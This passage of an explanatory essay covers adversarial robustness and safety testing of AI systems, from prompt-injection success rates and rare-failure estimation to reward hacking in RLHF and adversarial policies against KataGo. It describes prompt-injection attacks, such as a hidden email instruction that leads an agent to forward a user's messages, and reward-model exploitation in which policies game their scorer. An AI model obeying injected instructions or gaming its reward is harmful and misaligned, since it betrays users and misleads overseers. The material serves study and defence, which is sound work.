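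OpenAI has made some progress on this by training a language model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then using its attacks in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as highly effective against the models and scenarios it was trained on, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to its attacks. This shows that developers can automate a strong attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker finds the worst input.

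Results are also hard to reproduce because companies often change their models and filters without announcing it. If an attack works in March and fails in April, the company may have made the model more robust, added a filter or patched that one attack, and an outsider cannot tell which. Researchers therefore cannot compare two defences as they could on a fixed image classifier.

### Reasons for more optimism

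Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped simplifying them. Researchers could have studied toy problems for language models, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but most chose attackers without artificial limits. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something similar in 2018. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that cannot solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving open-ended ones. This does not always follow, since a company can make attacks unprofitable without solving the norm-ball problem.

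Avoiding certain outputs might also be easier than always giving correct ones. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, so the right output depends on the input, whereas a language model only has to avoid forbidden outputs whatever the input. Some researchers hope to do this by detecting and blocking patterns in the model's internal activity that come before forbidden behaviour. Rando and colleagues reply that similar detectors for adversarial images eventually failed against newer attacks, and that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless alone.

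A model can trivially satisfy the ban by refusing every request. A useful model, however, has to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, such as a chemistry student's questions. This is again a classification problem, so although the flat ban is simpler to state, most of the difficulty remains.

Perhaps no single model needs to be robust if several layers of protection make failure unlikely enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that detect queries on certain risky topics and have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems clearly protect users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test complicated and secret defences,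 which may leave serious weaknesses undiscovered. These defences can both benefit users and hinder research, and a company answerable for a product has good reason to put its users first.

Newer models seem to be harder to attack. OpenAI, for example, calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attempts to obtain forbidden output. Rando and colleagues grant that the trend may be real, but they think developers may have made ordinary attacks less likely to work while barely improving the worst case, since most models still produce harmful text under some attack. Prompt injection allows a better test of this than rates of harmful output, which depend on the judge used to score the output.

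### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The user, who is usually the attacker in attempts to obtain forbidden text, is the victim here and may never see the attack.

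Success is easier to check for attacks on agents than for attempts to elicit harmful text, because a program can look in the outbox to see whether the agent forwarded the messages. Rando and colleagues agree that the attacker's goal is often clear, but the other difficulties they describe remain. The attacker can write anything and may spread the attack over many steps. A fair test needs a realistic set of working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers simulate the tools and go back to using a language model as judge. A judge is also necessary when the harm is in what the agent writes, for example when hidden text leads it to praise a bad product.

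Researchers have also found the weakness in a commercial product. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions could extract data without the user doing anything.

### What the published rates measure

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A rate may describe how often a single attempt succeeds, how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, or how often an attacker who adapts to the model succeeds.

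Two versions of a test by the security firm Gray Swan show that the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the older version, which Anthropic later replaced because Claude models resisted nearly all of its attacks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the new version, called IPI, with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

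Other tests vary the agent's environment. VentureBeat compares an agent that writes code in a restricted setting with one that operates a graphical interface, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on agents that browse the web. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of the Fable 5 system card, reports a result against an adaptive attacker.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, which come through the chat, from indirect attacks, which come through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the August figures, and Cross gives the October figures.

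| Model | Test | What the rate covers | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan, older version | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a screen | 1 and 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8% and 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
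| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | IPI | 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% and 2.0% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Agent browsing the web | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI, direct and indirect | Average over attacks | 0.05% and 3.77% | TechRepublic |
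| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI, direct and indirect | Average over attacks | 0.01% and 2.87% | Cross |

Repeated attempts raise any nonzero success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attacks on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time. Gray Swan found a rate of 63%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The increase is still large enough that a single-attempt rate gives a company little information about how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

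The risk implied by Fable 5's 0.41% also depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. In the first case, if the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. In the second, the attacker would succeed in about one in 244.

An average success rate also doesn't show how widely an attacker could reuse one successful attack. OpenAI reports that 2.87% of indirect attacks worked against GPT-6 Sol, or about one in 35, and Anthropic points out that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

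The same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another, as Opus 4.6 was in coding and in using a computer through its screen. Safeguards helped in the second setting, but an attacker given 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, but if these were a random sample of the scenarios that agents meet, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with successful attacks in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios.

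The result also depends on who writes the attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red to generate the direct attacks in its test. A low attack success rate in that test is weaker evidence about other attackers, as it was for image classifiers trained on a one-step attack. A list of existing attacks, such as IPI's, also leaves out attacks that someone might invent after studying a particular model. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, turns attack methods the company had seen in real use into new tests on long office tasks. It reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models, which it says no other known benchmark has managed. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but it uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgement to check outcomes such as stolen data.

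These figures support the view that newer models are harder to attack, and more strongly than Rando and colleagues allow. On IPI, attackers' success rate over 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, released in September, did better than any of its earlier models. A test with many attempts is closer to the worst case than an average over single attempts, so the improvement is not confined to easy attacks, though it does not show that the models are safe in the worst case. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

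### The threat model for an agent

Consider an agent that manages someone's email. The attacker can write any text and put it in any message, web page or file that the agent may read. They can buy the same product, rehearse in private and send the version that works to as many people as they like. The threat model should therefore set no limit on the input and should state how many attempts the attacker gets, n. The quantity to keep low is

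$$\Pr\left[f(x_i) \in H \text{ for at least one } i \le n\right]$$

The attacker can choose any input x_i after seeing the results of earlier ones, and f(x_i) includes the agent's actions as well as its words. H might contain every action that sends private messages to an address the user did not choose. The tester should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, since an agent that never sends email would score perfectly.

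Because H describes actions, a developer can check for them just before they happen, however the attacker worded the input. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system, FIDES, that prevents indirect prompt injection by controlling the flow of information. Such controls track which data came from untrusted sources and restrict what those data can influence. One possible rule would stop an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending private messages to a new address. This rule would hold for every possible email without needing a norm ball, but it would also block a user who wanted to forward those messages.

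## Safety: rare failures when nobody is attacking

A driverless train can hit a person because fog hid them from its camera. Here, AI safety concerns harmful failures like this one that arise from the conditions of use, while AI security concerns failures that someone causes on purpose. The two overlap because an attack can also injure people, and some researchers use "AI safety" to cover both.

The cause of a failure affects how often it happens. Weather does not adapt to a train's software, so situations that the train handles badly do not become more common, but an attacker who discovers such a situation may be able to recreate it every day. A failure that happens by chance on one journey in a billion may therefore be tolerable, but it may no longer be if someone can trigger it. Some cases fall in between, such as when a training process exploits the errors of a reward model (a model that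 scores another model's outputs) although nobody intends an attack.

### The arithmetic of testing

If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Passing such a test is poor evidence of safety, because a system that fails ten times as often would also pass about 99% of the time.

A clean test does put a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1−p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

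$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean trials show only that the rate is below about three in a million. To show that it is below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion clean trials, or about 4.7 billion if one of them fails. A system that meets the target can still fail this test. If its true rate is one in two billion, it has only about a 22% chance of completing three billion trials without a failure.

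Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one accident bad enough to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident the car is worth releasing. For 95% confidence it would need about 300 million miles without an accident, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour more than 11 years.

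The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the company retrains the car's software after an accident, it can't simply add the earlier miles to the later ones.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing is slow because most trials go to situations that the system handles easily. If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of situation, a tester can save time by searching for them as an adversary would, even if no real adversary exists.

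Uesato and colleagues tried this on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose but, unlike an attacker, only from the range that the agents would ordinarily meet, so every failure could have happened by chance.

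To search efficiently, the tester needs some idea of where failures are likely, but a good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples. After training on about 300,000 episodes (runs from start to finish), one humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000. So Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker, to train a program that predicts the chance of failure from a given start. Their tester draws many starts, runs the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. Making the predictions takes very little computation compared with running the agent.

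| Task | Agent | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents of each kind. An estimate counted as good if it had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

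For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent needed for training. Developers often test for much less time than they train, so they could easily conclude that such an agent never falls.

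Random testing is also poor at choosing between good agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

The predictor helps only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker versions. A simpler search, which reran the starts that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others.

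### From a failure to a failure rate

A search can reveal that a car crashes on a certain icy bend, but not whether the car will meet such a bend every week or once in a century. A developer needs to know this to decide whether to release the car. Testing dangerous situations more often than they occur makes failures look too common, so the tester has to correct for it. The standard method is importance sampling:

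$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here x_t is the situation in trial t, and c_t is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. P is how likely the situation is in real use, and Q is how likely the tester was to pick it. If the tester was a thousand times more likely to pick a situation than it is to occur in real use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure.

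For example, suppose icy bends make up one in 10,000 stretches of road, but a tester devotes 500 of 1,000 trials to them. The car crashes in 10 of those 500 trials and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two in a million.

That figure is reliable only if the car hardly ever crashes elsewhere. The 500 clean trials on other roads show only that the failure rate there is below about 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. If the tester has overlooked some other danger, the estimate will usually be much too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the testing needed. It also helps that their predictor tends to overestimate risk, because it learned from weaker agents. For the humanoid, they made it assign higher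 risk to unfamiliar starts.

The method also requires the tester to know P. In a simulator, the programmer decides how often each kind of track appears, but on real roads someone has to estimate how often ice, glare and fallen branches occur. Any error in those estimates carries over to the computed failure rate.

### Rare failures of language models

The same problem arises when a language model answers a large number of requests. If one answer in 100 million is seriously harmful, a model that gives a billion answers a day will give about ten seriously harmful ones a day. A test on 10,000 typical requests would have only about a 0.01% chance of producing even one.

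Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is 1 if the output has some specified property and 0 if it does not. They note that random sampling gives the same answer, zero, for almost any probability far below one over the number of samples. It therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their own experiments cover a simple case, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token and the property is that it chooses one particular token.

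Later work has moved towards more realistic behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each request in a sample will elicit a certain behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast how the model will behave at a larger scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activations instead of text, because text is made of separate tokens and is hard to search in small steps. It aims to measure the total probability of failure, and stresses that finding one failure does not reveal this.

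A model can also give different answers to the same request, because it usually picks each token partly at random. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often those random choices lead to a rare failure. The method generates many answers at once and uses the model's internal activity to regularly shift computation towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. It needs no extra training, unlike methods that must first learn which answers to sample. In tests on small and large models, it gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

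All these estimates depend on where the inputs come from. A failure rate of one in 100 million for ordinary users is a poor guide to the rate for someone who writes thousands of requests to provoke the failure, because those requests don't come from D.

### The safety case for a driverless train

Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how to build part of one for a driverless regional train. They start with a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels in the training data, then break each weakness down into specific goals with yes-or-no requirements.

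Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a train's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. In assessing its robustness, they separate deliberate attacks from natural variation. The train's risk analysis had found a negligible chance that anyone would create adversarial examples to take control of the system, so they limited their evidence of robustness to natural variation. Their safety case still requires a written argument for why the detector does not need to withstand attacks, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways has to approve that argument.

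To cover natural variation, they derive a list of difficult conditions from the train's operational design domain. It contains sensor noise, poor lighting, bad weather, partly hidden objects, geometrical changes to the image, and faults outside the sensor such as dust or droplets on the lens. For each condition i, the detector must reach a minimum score:

$$PI(D_i) \ge v_i$$

D_i is a set of images showing the condition, and PI is a performance measure. For this detector, a suitable measure is the area where the marked track and the real one overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The threshold v_i depends on how likely and how severe the condition is.

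Real images of rare conditions are scarce, so the engineers may have to alter ordinary ones, for example by changing their brightness. They then have to show that the artificial images are a fair substitute. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking that the detector scores about equally well on real and artificial images, and that the two kinds produce similar activity inside the network.

The requirement applies to each condition separately, so a good score in sunshine cannot make up for a bad one in fog. But the score within each condition is still an average. A detector could score 0.90 in fog while completely missing the track in 20 of 1,000 images, as long as it averaged about 0.92 on the rest. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that dangerous failures are rare.

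No list of conditions is certain to be complete either. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this and also require a search for unknown conditions that make the detector perform badly. Imagining an adversary is useful in that search, even though the safety case has ruled out real attackers.

### When a safety case can leave attackers out

Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out attacks: attacks are unlikely, and even academics doubt the benefit of testing and training models against them. Only the first is a good reason to ignore the risk. If attacks were likely and adversarial training did not help, the railway would need some other protection, such as a second type of sensor.

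Whether successful attacks are rare enough to ignore depends on how much risk the railway can accept. Suppose it aims for no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours of operation. If a successful attack happened every ten million hours and each one were fatal, attacks would cause 100 times as many fatal accidents as the target allows.

Attackers are less likely to use adversarial examples when simpler attacks are available. Someone who wants to derail a train can put a heavy object on the line, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, and knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it subtly. The safety case must still cover objects on the line, regardless of who put them there.

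Other facts weigh against the exclusion. The train runs in an open environment, so an attacker could put up a patterned board beside the track. If many trains used the same detector, one successful pattern might work on all of them. An attack could also suddenly become more likely if somebody published such a pattern. The approval should therefore list the assumptions made about motive, access and available tools, and the experts should review it when any of these change.

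By these standards, the exclusion is plausible for the train if its assumptions hold, but not for a spam filter, because people try to get past spam filters every day and profit when they succeed.

### A component and the system around it

The track detector is only one part of the train. Missing the track in one image may do no harm if the detector finds it in the next, but a small error at the wrong moment could cause an accident. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence in the whole system.

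Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, examined this relationship in an experimental Boeing system that steers aeroplanes along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the plane moves, and the camera takes another picture. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

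Analysing every possible image would be impractical, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's mistakes on 11,108 images. The network identified the position correctly in 62.39% of them and the heading in 69.99%. The researchers combined the table with simple models of the controller and the plane, and used a program to calculate the probability that the plane would eventually break one of the limits.

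The published probabilities show that a component can make errors much more often than the whole system fails. If the plane starts on the centre line and heads straight, there is about a 39% chance that errors in the first estimates will make the controller turn when it should go straight. None of these turns immediately breaks a limit. After two rounds of looking and steering, the chance that the plane has broken one is about 1%, because the controller usually corrects a wrong turn or at least does not make it worse. This would still be far too high for a real aeroplane, and the risk grows over a longer journey.

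Some errors matter much more than others, and a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. In the same model, a plane that is on the centre line but already heading right has about a 9.5% chance of turning too far in the next step, compared with about 0.6% if it is heading left. TaxiNet is better at recognising a left heading, and its errors there are less likely to produce a second turn in the same direction.

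*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also starts from the view that some vision errors are more dangerous than others. Its method works backwards from unsafe states, such as a plane leaving the taxiway, to find the earlier states from which the system would reach them. Testers can then concentrate on the images the camera would produce in those earlier states, instead of searching all possible images.

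Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks TaxiNet's internal activity for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. About 82% of the images passed, and accuracy on these was higher, at 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. The guard also lowered the calculated probability that the whole system would break the limits, without any change to the network.

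In the model, failures on different images are independent, so three in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time. But in reality, fog or a dirty lens would probably affect all three images. Errors that persist across images are also more dangerous than isolated ones, because the controller has no correct estimate to recover with.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. Even if both assumptions hold, the table may miss rare errors. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.14%. A later paper, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025), partly removes the assumption of constant conditions. It uses a separate table for each kind of environment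 and calculates an upper limit on the system's error probability that holds however the environments alternate.

Local robustness can still contribute to the safety of a system. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) argue that checking a network's robustness to input changes cannot by itself guarantee that the system is safe. They instead use the check while the system is running. If a small change to the current input could alter the network's output, the controller treats that output as less trustworthy and can act more cautiously. A second check tests whether the network's confidence is high enough.

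In one simulation, a warehouse robot had to decide at each point whether to continue or wait for another moving object to pass. The researchers required at least a 75% chance of completing the journey without a collision, and looked for the best trade-offs between safety and speed. Each check improved these trade-offs, and using both worked best.

The other example was a system that alerts inattentive drivers in a partly automated car. The system had to balance risk against annoying the driver. The measured gap between the available compromises and those possible with perfect perception was about 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. In this example, local robustness was useful evidence about when to trust the network, but the simpler confidence check was more useful.

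### How European rules separate the goals

The European Union's AI Act also separates safety from security. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. It separately requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A shop's striped awning that confuses a car's camera would fall under the first requirement, but the second would apply if someone had put up the same pattern to confuse the camera.

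According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission also separated robustness from cybersecurity when it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for supporting specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a resulting standard, regulators will presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard, defines its subject as resilience against "malicious third parties". It covers adversarial examples and includes a section on what testers should assume the attacker knows. It calls for measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so a provider could still argue that some attacks are too unlikely to matter. The provider would need to make that argument in the cybersecurity documents, and could not replace it with evidence that the system performs well in bad weather.

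Neither standard is ready. CEN and CENELEC sent the cybersecurity draft out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard in January 2027. Work on robustness is less advanced. On its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), CEN and CENELEC had published the quality management standard by July 2026 but were still developing the one on risk management.

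The EU has also postponed the legal deadlines, partly so that the standards would be available first. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in products that already fall under EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

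### A threat model for safety

For safety, the threat model has to describe the conditions in which the system will work, how often each occurs, and how much harm a failure would do. The quantity to keep low is the expected harm:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i \Pr(i)\,\Pr(\text{failure} \mid i)\,h_i$$

Here i is a condition within the operational design domain, such as fog or low sun, and h_i is the average harm from a failure in that condition. A failure means the whole system does something harmful, such as a train hitting a person, not merely that one network mislabels an image.

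Suppose a train spends 1% of its hours in fog, where it has one harmful failure per 100,000 hours. In clear weather it has one per ten million hours. Fog and clear weather then cause about the same number of failures, but a tester who picked hours at random would spend only 1% of the test in fog. If the average failure in fog does ten times as much harm as one in clear weather, perhaps because the train brakes later, fog accounts for about 91% of the risk.

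The adversary in this threat model is imaginary, so the tester can give them full knowledge of the system and let them choose any situation within the operating conditions, including unlikely combinations such as low sun and a wet lens. The adversary succeeds only if the whole system causes harm. The tester then has to estimate how often each situation the adversary finds would occur, and use random trials to look for failures the search missed. Operators also need to know when the train is outside its operating conditions, for example because the fog is thicker than any in the tests, so that the train can slow down or stop.

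## Safety when a training process finds the errors

When developers train one model to earn high scores from another, the training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that the scorer overrates. The scorer's errors therefore come up far more often than they would by chance, even though nobody intends an attack. Fog, by contrast, can make a train's detector fail, but it does not become more common where the detector is weakest.

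### How the loop works

The usual scorer is a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Developers train it on comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. A standard formula turns the scores r of answers A and B into a predicted preference:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people would prefer A about 88% of the time.

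In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained is called the policy. In a repeated cycle, the policy answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it overrates length. Early in training, the policy's answers get longer and more informative. Later, the policy adds padding, and the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

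*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy as an "adaptive adversary" of the reward model. The policy changes in response to the scores it gets, much as an attacker adapts to a particular defence.

### When the score and the quality part

Measuring true quality throughout training would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

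They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy, π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy gives answer y. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and grows as the policy favours answers that were rare before optimisation. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

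With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers quality. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

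Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where rules such as "longer is better" stop working. Random errors in the scores can't explain it. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise that varied as much as the quality, half of any increase in score would, on average, be a gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall.

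Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. Making the policy larger had little effect on where quality peaked. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point by subtracting from its score. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve quality at any given distance from that starting point, though this result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also leave out cases where people misjudge an answer, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately.

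In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth was slow either way. Under their theory, the limit on the policy's divergence should also rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 500 times as much data, a developer could raise the limit by only about 6.2, slightly more than the divergence produced by choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

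### Making the scorer harder to fool

One remedy is to search for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. Of the three leading reward models they tested, one gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the target.

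The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the resulting model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, though the whole process took about three times as much computation. In the tests with a gold model, the best quality reached was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality declined later and more gradually. The method also misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

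Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of adversarial training and tested the results by editing bad answers step by step to try to make them outscore good ones. Simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, succeeded for 93% of answers before the training and 63% after. When a language model suggested the replacement words, the success rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although the attack needed more edits. Robustness to one kind of attack often did not transfer to another.

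Even so, policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point. A language model acting as judge preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary policies' answers in 39–43%. The most heavily hardened reward model was slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary preferences but produced better policies. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not fully predict how well it will work in training.

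A developer can also look for exploits during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Their attacking policy, trained only to cheat on programming tasks, also became more sycophantic. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others.

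### Beating programs that are better than any human

Reward models make many mistakes even on ordinary answers, so the problem might disappear as scorers improve. Researchers can test this in the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any person. One of them, KataGo, learned mostly by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early. When the researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained again, the new adversary learned a better strategy, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the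 game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo, a Go program, chooses moves by examining possible continuations, which are counted as visits. At 4,096 visits per move, where it plays well beyond human strength, it lost 97% of 1,000 games to an adversary trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo. At 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

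In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that a simple method of judging whether stones are safe would work in more than 99.9% of cases. Games between two copies of the same program would then rarely contain the positions needed to correct the method.

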